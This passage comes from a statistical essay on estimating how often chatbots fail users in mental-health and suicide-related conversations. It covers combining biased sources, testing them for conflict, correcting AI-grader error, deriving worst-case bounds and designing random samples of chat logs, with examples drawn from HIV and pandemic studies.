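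The 60% figure matters most. Mengesha and colleagues applied it from January 2024 to July 2025. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most of that period, and they note that they had no data on earlier models. Recalculating the 2025 total, assuming steady growth in users, gives about 4.1 million failures, 3.2 million of them before August. But when OpenAI had clinicians compare GPT-4o with the October 2025 model, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model. If the newer model's rate was 8%, GPT-4o's would be about 17% instead of 60%. The 2024 total would then be about 0.7 million, and the failure rate would have fallen by about 15% from 2024 to 2025 instead of by 44%. The clinicians graded different conversations from those used in the automated tests, so 17% isn't necessarily more accurate.

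The number of people at risk is uncertain in both directions. OpenAI explains that to catch a useful share of the relevant conversations, its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. An evidence synthesis would write this link as an equation:

true share = flagged share × (share of flags that are right) ÷ (share of true cases flagged)

If half the flags are correct and the system catches 80% of true cases, a flagged share of 0.15% means a true share of 0.09%. If 90% are correct and the system catches half of true cases, the true share is 0.27%. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while Mengesha and colleagues ask about any user who seeks support over suicidal thoughts. A survey of users could provide a check from outside the company. Mengesha and colleagues mention one from October 2025, in which 35% of US adults aged 18–49 reported using AI tools for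 mental health support at least weekly, but that group is far broader than people with suicidal thoughts.

Assuming independence is a problem here too. To express uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed with 95% probability that the true number of failures was within a factor of two of their estimate, and the true number of conversations within a factor of 1.5. They drew random values of the two independently, but failures are a subset of conversations, and both estimates come from the same user counts and the same 0.15%. As a result, about one draw in ten for 2024 has more failures than conversations in which a failure could occur. Drawing the user counts, the 0.15% and the failure share separately, and then multiplying them, would avoid this.

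That approach would also account for the tests' bias. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's tests overstate the failure rate by 2 to 50 times, as the invented audit does, and that the figure of 4 million conversations in 2024 could be off by a factor of three either way. The estimate would then be about 240,000 failures, with a 95% range of 34,000 to 1.7 million. The published 2.4 million is above that range because it applies the test scores to ordinary conversations without correction.

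Mengesha and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in the totals, because a constant bias affects both years equally. Their classification gives 58.6% weight to the case where use grew while the failure rate fell. A constant error in the 0.15% would cancel out, but the bias of the tests might not, because developers improve a model on the kinds of conversation they test, and scores could rise faster than performance in ordinary use. OpenAI's estimates suggest this effect is not large, since undesired self-harm replies in real traffic fell by an estimated 65% after the October update, close to the fall it measured in its tests. However, both figures come from OpenAI and may rely on the same classifier or grading rules.

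Other companies' chatbots add a further unknown. By December 2025, the chain of estimates includes about 243 million weekly US users, of whom about 90 million used chatbots other than ChatGPT. Google, whose Gemini was the second most popular chatbot, had published no comparable figure for users at risk by May 2026. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. If the other chatbots failed three times as often as ChatGPT, the total for that month would be about 220,000 instead of 127,000. The HIV model borrows figures in a better way, because it assumes that groups are similar within a stated factor rather than identical.

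Outside audits could replace some of the company's scores if they measure the same failure. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that researchers found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. A reply without a referral can still discourage suicide, so an analyst would need to regrade the replies before adding that audit to the model.

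## What does it mean when the sources agree or disagree?

A joint model produces an estimate even when its sources contradict each other. If one source implies a failure rate of 0.1% and another implies 3%, the combined estimate may be about 0.5%, which neither source supports. Analysts therefore check whether the sources are compatible before relying on the combined estimate. They also need to ask why sources agree, because sources that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

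### Predicting one source from the others

The usual check is to set one source aside, estimate the same quantity from the remaining sources, and compare the two results. Statisticians call this node-splitting, because it splits one unknown quantity (a node in the diagram of the model) into two copies that draw on different data. Presanis and colleagues measure the gap between the copies with a conflict p-value:

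c = 2 × min(Pr(δ > 0), Pr(δ < 0))

Here δ is the difference between the two copies, usually on a logarithmic or similar scale. A value of c near 0 means strong conflict, so Presanis and colleagues concede that c may be misnamed.

In the invented example with an audit, a corpus and a survey, the audit and corpus together imply a true failure rate of about 0.39%, while the survey implies 0.80%. Both figures are very uncertain. If we repeatedly draw a random value from each distribution, the survey's value is higher about 78% of the time and lower about 22%, so c is about 0.45, which is no evidence of conflict.

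But the sources could hardly have failed this test, because the assumed bias ranges are so wide. The value of c would fall below 0.05 only if the survey implied a rate about six times higher or lower than the other two sources did. In the example, 30% of people surveyed had noticed a failure, but any result from about 3% to 67% would have passed. Wide bias ranges may be realistic, but they also make conflicts between sources harder to detect. If the analyst had ignored bias, the audit's 4% would have conflicted with the other two figures.

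The same thing happened in a model of the 2009 flu pandemic in England. Presanis and colleagues compared two estimates of how many people had fallen ill, one mainly from blood tests for past infection and the other from doctors' consultations, hospital records and deaths. They found evidence of conflict among children but none among adults, because few adults had given blood samples and the blood-test estimate for them was too uncertain to contradict the other. The conflict did not show up as a poor fit to the data because the model's estimate of the share of infections that cause symptoms had fallen to an implausible level.

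### Two clashing studies of HIV

Presanis and colleagues also tested a model of HIV among women at prenatal clinics, which other researchers had built to help decide whether clinics should screen everyone or only high-risk groups. Two of its 12 data sources conflicted with the rest. In one, 12 of 882 women (1.4%) had injected drugs in the previous five years. In the other, 10 of 473 women who injected drugs (2.1%) had HIV.

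The published counts show why they clashed. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 29 women per 100,000 who both inject drugs and have HIV. The other sources lead to a much lower number:

- About 85 women per 100,000 had diagnosed HIV.
- Of 60 diagnosed women, 17 were born outside sub-Saharan Africa, which gives 24 per 100,000.
- Of those 17 women, four injected drugs, which gives 5.7 per 100,000.
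- Only 12 of 15 infected women who injected drugs had a diagnosis, so the total including undiagnosed women is about 7 per 100,000.

When the test leaves out the drug-use study, it relies on the 2.1% from the HIV study. That figure gives 7 per 100,000 only if 0.34% of women inject drugs, so the 1.4% looks too high. When the test leaves out the HIV study instead, it relies on the 1.4%, and the 2.1% looks too high. The test can't show which study is wrong, or whether the error is in the other sources, which at one step depend on just four women. Presanis and colleagues describe node-splitting as a guide to where analysts should look next.

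### Correcting for many tests

An analyst who tests every source may find some conflicts by chance. With 12 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). With 28 tests it is 76%. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2018) corrects for this by comparing each gap with the largest gap that chance would likely produce across all the tests. The calculation accounts for the tests reusing much of the same data.

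They applied it to a model of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland, which uses five figures:

| Source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Household survey | 35 of 1,536 men (2.3%) had had sex with men |
| Internet survey of men who have sex with men | 113 of 2,840 (4.0%) had diagnosed HIV |
| HIV testing centres | 136 of 2,725 (5.0%) had undiagnosed HIV |
| National register, lower limit | 836 diagnosed men |
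| National register, upper limit | 5,034 diagnosed men |

In a population of 15.7 million men, the two surveys imply about 14,300 diagnosed men, nearly three times the register's upper limit. An overall test found a conflict somewhere in the model (p = 0.001). When Presanis and colleagues set aside one source at a time, the household survey, the internet survey and the upper limit all had uncorrected p-values below 0.0001. After correction for 28 tests, the p-values were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.99 respectively.

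After the correction, the upper limit no longer seems to be in conflict, but the number of tests can't explain such a large change, since multiplying 0.0001 by the 28 tests gives only 0.0028. The corrected test also assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which probably fits badly here. Presanis and colleagues treat the results as exploratory when that assumption is doubtful. When they set aside both register figures together, the number of diagnosed men still conflicted with the surveys, with a corrected value of 0.03.

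The testing centres' figure passed easily, with a corrected value of 1.00, but it could not have failed, because none of the other sources contains information about undiagnosed infections. The check tests a source only if the other sources could have contradicted it.

### Conflict in quantities nobody observes

Setting a source aside sometimes leaves too little data to estimate the quantity of interest. In *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) ran into this problem with a model of a later wave of the same flu pandemic in the UK. The model estimates how many people were infected, fell ill, saw a doctor, went to hospital, entered intensive care or died. Nobody observes most of these numbers directly. A model of chatbot failures has similar unknowns, such as the number of conversations in which a user is at risk.

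Their method first estimates the number of people at one level of severity without the data from a more severe level. It then adds those data and checks how much more plausible the result would become with a small change to one assumption, such as the amount of random variation between levels. If the improvement is much larger than in simulations from the model, the sources may conflict.

For the intensive-care data, one of Yang and colleagues' two summary measures was 0.19 for children under five, 0.11 for people aged 15–44 and 0.03 for those 65 and over. They see possible conflict in all the groups aged 15 and over, but warn that the usual thresholds aren't very informative for this method. In data they simulated without any conflict, the same measure fell as low as 0.17. The evidence of conflict is therefore fairly weak except in the oldest group. Even there, the cause could be the data,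 the priors or a modelling choice, such as using intensive-care figures that distinguish only two broad age groups.

### Choosing a response

An analyst who finds a conflict can drop a source, widen its bias range, add a missing subgroup to the model, or report separate answers. The choice can change the result severalfold, as the original Polish study shows. Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, tried several assumptions about which sources were biased:

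| Assumption | Men in the group with HIV | Share of them undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the internet survey is biased | 9.9% (7.6–12.5%) | 93% |
| The internet survey and testing centres are equally biased | 2.3% (1.4–3.9%) | 68% |
| Both are biased, by any amounts | 1.6–11.0% | 59–95% |

The first two versions fit the data equally well. Rosinska and colleagues chose the second because people who volunteer for an HIV test are probably at higher risk than those who don't. They also doubted that 93% of infections were undiagnosed, because a 2004 study had found about 40%. In their chosen version, both sources overstate the odds of infection by a factor of about 6.5. The testing centres' figure was therefore probably far too high, and no conflict test could have detected the error.

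Dropping a source makes sense when there is a reason to distrust it apart from the disagreement, for example if a corpus turns out to consist largely of automated prompts. Dropping it only because it is the outlier narrows the final range without adding information, and the remaining sources may agree because they share a bias. In the prenatal model, dropping either of the two studies that disagree would remove much of the conflict, but the estimated share of women who inject drugs would be about 0.3% or 1.4%, depending on which study was dropped.

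Widening the bias range lets the analyst keep using the source's other information, such as how failures vary with age or topic. It is the better choice when the analyst has no specific reason to reject the source but was probably too confident about its bias. Analysts should reconsider the other sources' ranges at the same time, since the outlier may be the accurate one. Widening a range makes the result less precise, as the last row of the Polish table shows.

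Sometimes two sources disagree because they describe different people. Suppose a corpus has failures in 0.2% of conversations, while logs from people seeking emotional support have failures in 5%. If such conversations make up 4% of all chatbot use and the corpus contains hardly any of them, both sources can be right, and the overall rate is 0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 0.2%, or about 0.39%. This explanation requires an outside estimate of the subgroup's size and some evidence that the subgroup causes the difference. Without both, an analyst could explain away almost any conflict by inventing a subgroup.

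When the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, it is better to report an answer for each. In Poland, that would mean reporting 2.3% under one assumption and 9.9% under the other. Averaging them would give about 6%, which lies outside both intervals. Separate answers also show what new evidence would help, in this case HIV tests on a representative sample. For chatbots, reporting separate answers will often be the most defensible choice, because outsiders have no unbiased source for testing the explanations.

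### Agreement between sources that share a bias

Conflict tests can't detect an error that affects every source equally, because each source then predicts the others well. Suppose that 0.2% of a chatbot's replies are failures, and that two research teams use the same AI grader. It catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of good replies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who estimate how often Pinterest users see material that breaks its rules, give a formula for what such a grader will find:

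measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

θ is the true rate, r the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Here the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8%, or about 1.18%. If each team grades 50,000 replies, they might count 581 and 597 failures, or 1.16% and 1.19%. Pooling the results gives a 95% interval of 1.11% to 1.25%. The teams agree closely, and both are wrong by a factor of six.

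The two teams' measured rates would be close even if their chatbots failed at different rates. If the second team had tested a chatbot that failed twice as often, it would have measured a rate of only 1.36%, because most of the flags are false alarms.

A team that knows r and f can correct the measured rate by rearranging the formula:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This gives the right answer, 0.2%. But if the team thought f was 0.8% instead of 1%, it would get 0.42%, and if it thought f was 1.2%, it would get a negative rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops confidence intervals for rates corrected this way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using the same values of r and f for several chatbots. If the grader's accuracy differs between them, the correction can introduce bias and even make the worse chatbot look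 better.

Using a different AI grader for each study helps less than one might expect, because different graders can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models pick the better of two answers. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers estimated that the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

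*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which suggests choosing graders from different companies. But in the newer tests, using different companies made almost no difference. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Google models. It was only 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a smaller open one. Looking for rare failures is a different task, so these figures may not carry over to graders that do it.

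*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI grader and found that they agreed with each other more than with human labels, so having people grade a random sample of the replies is a better check than adding a second AI grader.

Agreement is more convincing when the sources have unrelated biases. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, consider it especially persuasive when those biases would push the results in opposite directions. For chatbots, an audit's figure is probably too high and a survey's too low, so if an audit graded by people gave 0.6% and a survey gave 0.5%, bias would be unlikely to explain the match. In the invented example, the audit gave 4% and the survey gave 0.18%. The audit's figure is about 22 times the survey's, and a difference in that direction would be expected from their biases, so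 neither figure confirms the other or proves it wrong.

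## What limits on the rate hold without assuming independence?

The easiest limit to defend is a lower bound, which outsiders can calculate by dividing the number of distinct, verified failures by the largest credible exposure. This bound holds even if every source is badly skewed, because skewed selection can only leave failures out of the count.

A count of known failures gives a lower bound on the rate if the failures are distinct, so that a death in two databases counts once, and verified, because the AI Incident Database accepts allegations. Mengesha and colleagues describe incident databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, but the composite stories must be removed first, which leaves six individual self-harm cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. If all six are genuine, and there were at most 36 million relevant conversations (three times the estimate of 12 million), the rate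 is at least one failure in six million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate from company figures is 33%, which is two million times higher.

Incident reports can raise the lower bound on the failure rate, but the upper bound stays at 100% however many there are, because they record only failures. The unreported conversations might all have gone well or all have gone badly. To lower the upper bound, someone has to read conversations and find some in which the chatbot did not fail.

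Floors and ceilings therefore need different checks on the grader. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI grader rated about 22% of their 15,555 health conversations as high-risk. One of the researchers read 128 of these and tied each to a specific failing, such as dosage advice without safeguards. That supports a floor for these users. The researchers did not check the conversations the grader had passed for risky replies, so the 22% is not a ceiling. When the grader was also given what users had revealed in earlier conversations, it no longer passed roughly a quarter of the conversations it had passed before.

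### The worst-case range for a corpus

A corpus contains successes as well as failures, so it gives both limits. Suppose that it holds a fraction f of all conversations, and that a share p of those contain a failure. Then:

rate = f × p + (1 − f) × q

Here q is the failure rate in the conversations that outsiders can't read. Without assumptions, q could be anything from 0 to 1, which gives:

f × p ≤ rate ≤ f × p + (1 − f)

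The width of this range is 1 − f, the share of conversations that nobody outside has seen. For a corpus in which 0.5% of conversations contain a failure, the limits are:

| Share of all conversations in the corpus | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25% | 50.25% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 90.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.0005% | 99.9005% |

The last row is almost uninformative, and real corpora probably cover an even smaller share of traffic. Even if the 202,590 conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected averaged 20 user messages each, they would hold about four million messages, or 0.02% of the 18 billion that ChatGPT received each week in mid-2025.

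The economist Charles Manski introduced this kind of range. His *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) showed that when some outcomes are missing for unknown reasons, knowing the lowest and highest possible values is enough to limit the average. Economists now call the general approach partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines a quantity as partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values smaller than the logical range but larger than a single point. Capture-recapture, by contrast, gives a single total only under an assumption that Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show to be untestable.

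An old objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers, but he later played it down for this reason. Manski recommends starting with the worst case and then adding assumptions, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range. He also warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

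### Adding one assumption at a time

Epidemiologists faced the same missing-data problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020, health authorities had tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* that, without any assumption about untested people, the possible infection rates spanned at least 98 percentage points in each place.

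Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people. This seemed safe because doctors mostly tested people who had symptoms or a known contact. The upper bounds fell to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy, while the lower bounds stayed below 1%. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from errors in the tests. In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive, but they allowed for up to 40% of the negative results being wrong, and 19.5% + 0.4 × 80.5% is 51.7%.

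In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. Even with these wide ranges, dividing the deaths by the lower bound on infections showed that at most 8.6% of everyone infected had died, provided that the death count was right.

The equivalent assumption for chatbots is that ordinary conversations fail no more often than an audit's difficult prompts. An audit with a 4% failure rate would then cap the ordinary failure rate at 4%, before allowing for sampling error or grading mistakes. If a quarter of the answers that the grader passed were really failures, the cap would rise to 28% (4% + 0.25 × 96%). That fraction comes from health conversations that were riskier than average, so it is probably too pessimistic for most topics. The assumption is weakest for failures that develop slowly over long conversations.

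An old corpus could set a ceiling on today's rate if newer models fail no more often than older ones, but that assumption is hard to defend for health advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it, so the models themselves may not have become worse.

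Analysts can also assume a limit on how skewed a source is. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) limits how selective COVID-19 testing could have been, which makes the ranges much tighter but, as the paper acknowledges, less credible. For a corpus, the analyst might assume that the unseen failure rate q is between a fifth of p and three times p. With p at 0.5% and f at 0.1%, the range shrinks from nearly 0–100% to 0.1–1.5%. The size of the corpus hardly affects this result, which depends almost entirely on the two assumed limits.

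### Intersecting the ranges

If several sources each limit the same rate to a range, the true rate must lie in all of those ranges. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival. The data limit that chance to 40–70% for one doctor, 20–60% for another and 50–100% for the third, so it must be 50–60%. The first doctor's range doesn't affect the result, even though it is the narrowest.

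The table applies this to the invented audit, corpus and survey, now treating the assumed biases as firm limits:

| Source | Limits on its bias | Implied rate | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 2 to 50 times too high | 0.08–2% | 0.06–2.9% |
| Corpus | 3 times too low to 5 times too high | 0.10–1.5% | 0.07–2.1% |
| Survey | 1 to 20 times too low | 0.18–3.6% | 0.15–4.1% |
| All three | Every limit holds | 0.18–1.5% | 0.15–2.1% |

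The survey sets the lower bound and the corpus the upper, so removing the audit would not change the range. The Bayesian model gave a narrower range, 0.21–1.2%, because it assumed the biases were independent and would partly cancel out. The intersection doesn't need that assumption, so it would hold even if the audit and the corpus shared a grader, as long as each source stayed within its own limits.

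The combined range is correct only if every limit holds. If the corpus figure were four times too low, the true rate would be 2%, and the other two sources would not correct the 1.5% ceiling. The survey's floor also implicitly assumes that failures are spread evenly across conversations. Without that assumption, counting one failure for each person who noticed any gives a floor of 0.15%, before accounting for sampling error. Even this floor does not hold if many of the errors people thought they saw were false alarms.

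If sampling error gives each of three 95% intervals a 5% chance of missing, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 15%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the analyst can allow each source a third of it by using 98.3% intervals, as in the last column of the table. This works however the sampling errors are related, but it covers only sampling error. If the analyst is just 95% sure of each bias limit, the chances of those limits being wrong add up in the same way.

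If sampling error is ruled out, an empty intersection proves that at least one limit is wrong, but it doesn't show which. For example, if 97% of people in the survey had noticed a failure, the survey would imply a rate of at least 1.7%, above the corpus's ceiling of 1.5%. A result just short of this is more dangerous because it looks precise. If 94% had noticed a failure, the survey's floor would be 1.4% and the intersection would be 1.4–1.5%, even though the sources would be close to contradicting each other. Analysts should therefore publish the separate ranges along with the intersection.

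### What a random sample adds

All these limits on bias rest on judgement. A random sample of real conversations would replace much of that judgement with measurement. Researchers could ask for chat logs from users recruited by probability sampling, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its survey panel this way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have shown that collecting chat logs is practical. Their participants exported their histories with ChatGPT's own tool, and a program on each person's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. But they recruited paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so they warn against reading their percentages as national rates. In Europe, users can also request their data under privacy law, which is how *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained its data.

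Suppose researchers grade 2,000 independently drawn conversations and find ten failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.24–0.92%. That interval lies inside the range from the three biased sources, so those sources don't narrow it.

Researchers can also use the sample to calibrate the other sources. If the true rate is 0.24–0.92%, an audit that found 4% was between 4 and 17 times too high, rather than 2 to 50 times. If next year's audit finds 2%, they can infer a rate of roughly 0.12–0.46% without drawing a new sample. This works only if the audit's bias stays the same, which becomes less likely as companies train their models on known test questions.

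*Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025) uses an initial census to correct later samples of whichever families are easy to reach. The correction assumes that, among children with the same recorded characteristics, those in the sample are as likely to be vaccinated as those outside it. A similar correction for chatbots would have to assume that donors see failures as often as other users with the same recorded traits.

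For very rare failures, the sample may contain none at all. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% ceiling is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 300 conversations, the ceiling is 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations with no failures, which is likely only if the chatbot's true rate is well below that. Even at a true rate of one in 100,000, the sample would contain at least one failure about 26% of the time, raising the ceiling from 3 / n to at least 4.7 / n, where n is the number of conversations. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the ceiling with no observed failures rises to 3 / (0.8n), and the researchers need 37,500 conversations.

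### Clustering by user

The 3/n rule assumes independent conversations, but conversations from the same person aren't. Someone who asks about drug doses every day has many chances to receive the same bad advice. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the 754 users who had health conversations averaged 21 each. If each user had had exactly 21, and each conversation had carried the same 22% risk independently, over 99% of these users would have had at least one high-risk conversation. The actual share was 52–62%, depending on the country. Part of this gap arises because some people had only a few health conversations, so it doesn't measure only how much high-risk conversations cluster within users.

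Statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the number of conversations needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations from each user, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations of the same user in whether they contain a failure. The table shows what it takes to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 if ρ is 0.05:

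| Conversations per user | Design effect | Conversations needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 43,500 | 4,350 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 178,500 | 1,785 |

Taking more conversations from each person reduces the number of people needed, but never below 1,500 (30,000 × 0.05). ρ can't be estimated from a sample with no failures, so the cautious approach is to count users instead of conversations. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen users has a failure, the ceiling is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, however the failures cluster.

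That ceiling applies to the failure rate of the average user. For a rate across all conversations, heavy users must count for more, so the researchers need to know how much each person uses chatbots. Metering software can measure this without recording what was said. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) uses a panel whose members agreed to have their chatbot use and browsing logged, and it calculates its intervals by user. Because that panel is opt-in, it would need its own correction.

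### Refusal

Many people won't share their chat logs. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 27% of eligible ChatGPT users (767 of 2,884) completed a study that asked for their chat history. These users were experienced workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so the completion rate might be lower among the general public.

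Refusal brings back the worst-case formula, with f now standing for the share of selected people who donate. This table assumes that 0.5% of donors' conversations contain a failure, and leaves out sampling error:

| Share who donate | No limit on refusers | Refusers' rate at most 3 times higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.14–73.1% | 0.26–1.2% |
| 80% | 0.40–20.4% | 0.43–0.70% |

If ten of 2,000 independent conversations are failures, allowing for sampling error as well widens the ranges in the last column to 0.12–2.3% and 0.21–1.3%. At a donation rate of 27%, the random sample would give a slightly wider range than the three biased sources, which gave 0.15–2.1%. Persuading more people to take part would narrow the range more than grading extra conversations from those who already agreed.

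Refusal to donate logs could skew the estimated failure rate in either direction. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users were more likely to donate their logs if they had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if they had higher well-being or used the chatbot more intensively. Donors' logs would overstate the rate if failures are more common among users with lower well-being, but understate it if failures are more common in intensive use. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, which gives a single answer only if the model is right. Participants could also remove sensitive passages before uploading, and some of those passages may have contained failures.

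Correlation between a donor's conversations and refusals to donate each multiply the number of conversations needed, which is already large for very rare failures. Suppose that 27% of people donate ten conversations each, that ρ is 0.05, and that the failure rate among refusers could be three times the rate among donors. Ruling out an overall failure rate of one in 10,000 would then take about 107,000 conversations without a failure, from 10,700 donors, and researchers would have to approach about 40,000 chatbot users to get them.

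### Adding the sample to existing data

Researchers can combine a random sample with a biased source without assuming anything about how the biased source came about. Epidemiologists call the random part an "anchor stream". *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives the estimate in a simple form:

total = listed cases + (unlisted cases in the sample) / (share of the population sampled)

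In the Atlanta study of breast cancer recurrence, hospitals had correctly reported 64 recurrences among 1,029 patients. A random sample of 200 of those patients contained 31 recurrences, 19 of which were not on the hospitals' list. The sample covered 19.4% of patients, so those 19 represent about 98 unlisted recurrences, for a total of about 162. The 64 listed cases are counted directly, so the estimate does not depend on why hospitals reported them.

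Doerfler and colleagues used a refined version of the formula to estimate 161.5 recurrences, with an interval of 130 to 204. The sample alone gave 159.5, with an interval of 113 to 206, so adding the list made the interval about a fifth narrower. The ordinary capture-recapture estimate, which doesn't use the total number of patients, had a much wider interval of 120 to 263.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets four conditions for its design. People must learn that they are in the sample only after the other source has closed, so that neither the sample nor the other source affects the other. Researchers must be able to link results across the two sources. Hardly anyone may refuse, and the test must make no errors, although this last condition can be relaxed. Court filings could meet these conditions fairly well, but chatbot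 conversations fail those on refusal and linking.

A newer method starts from a biased sample of any kind instead of a list of cases. Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim (2026), in *Toward design-based inference for data integration*, count everything in the biased sample exactly and then draw a random sample only from the rest of the population. Applied to a corpus, the simplest version of their estimate uses the worst-case range formula, but with a measured value of q instead of a range from 0 to 1. In their simulations, the estimate stayed essentially unbiased even when people's outcomes affected whether they joined the biased sample, while methods that reweight that sample could be badly wrong.

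If the corpus holds 0.1% of chatbot conversations, it would add almost nothing to the estimate, because the random sample must cover the other 99.9%. But it can help researchers decide where to sample. Čiginas and colleagues use the biased data to find where outcomes vary most, then sample those parts more heavily. Suppose a corpus suggests that 5% of emotional-support conversations contain failures, against 0.2% of others, and that such conversations make up 4% of use. The best design samples them about five times as densely as the rest. A simple random sample would need nearly 50% more conversations to be as precise. If the corpus is misleading, the sample will be less efficient, but the estimate will still be valid.
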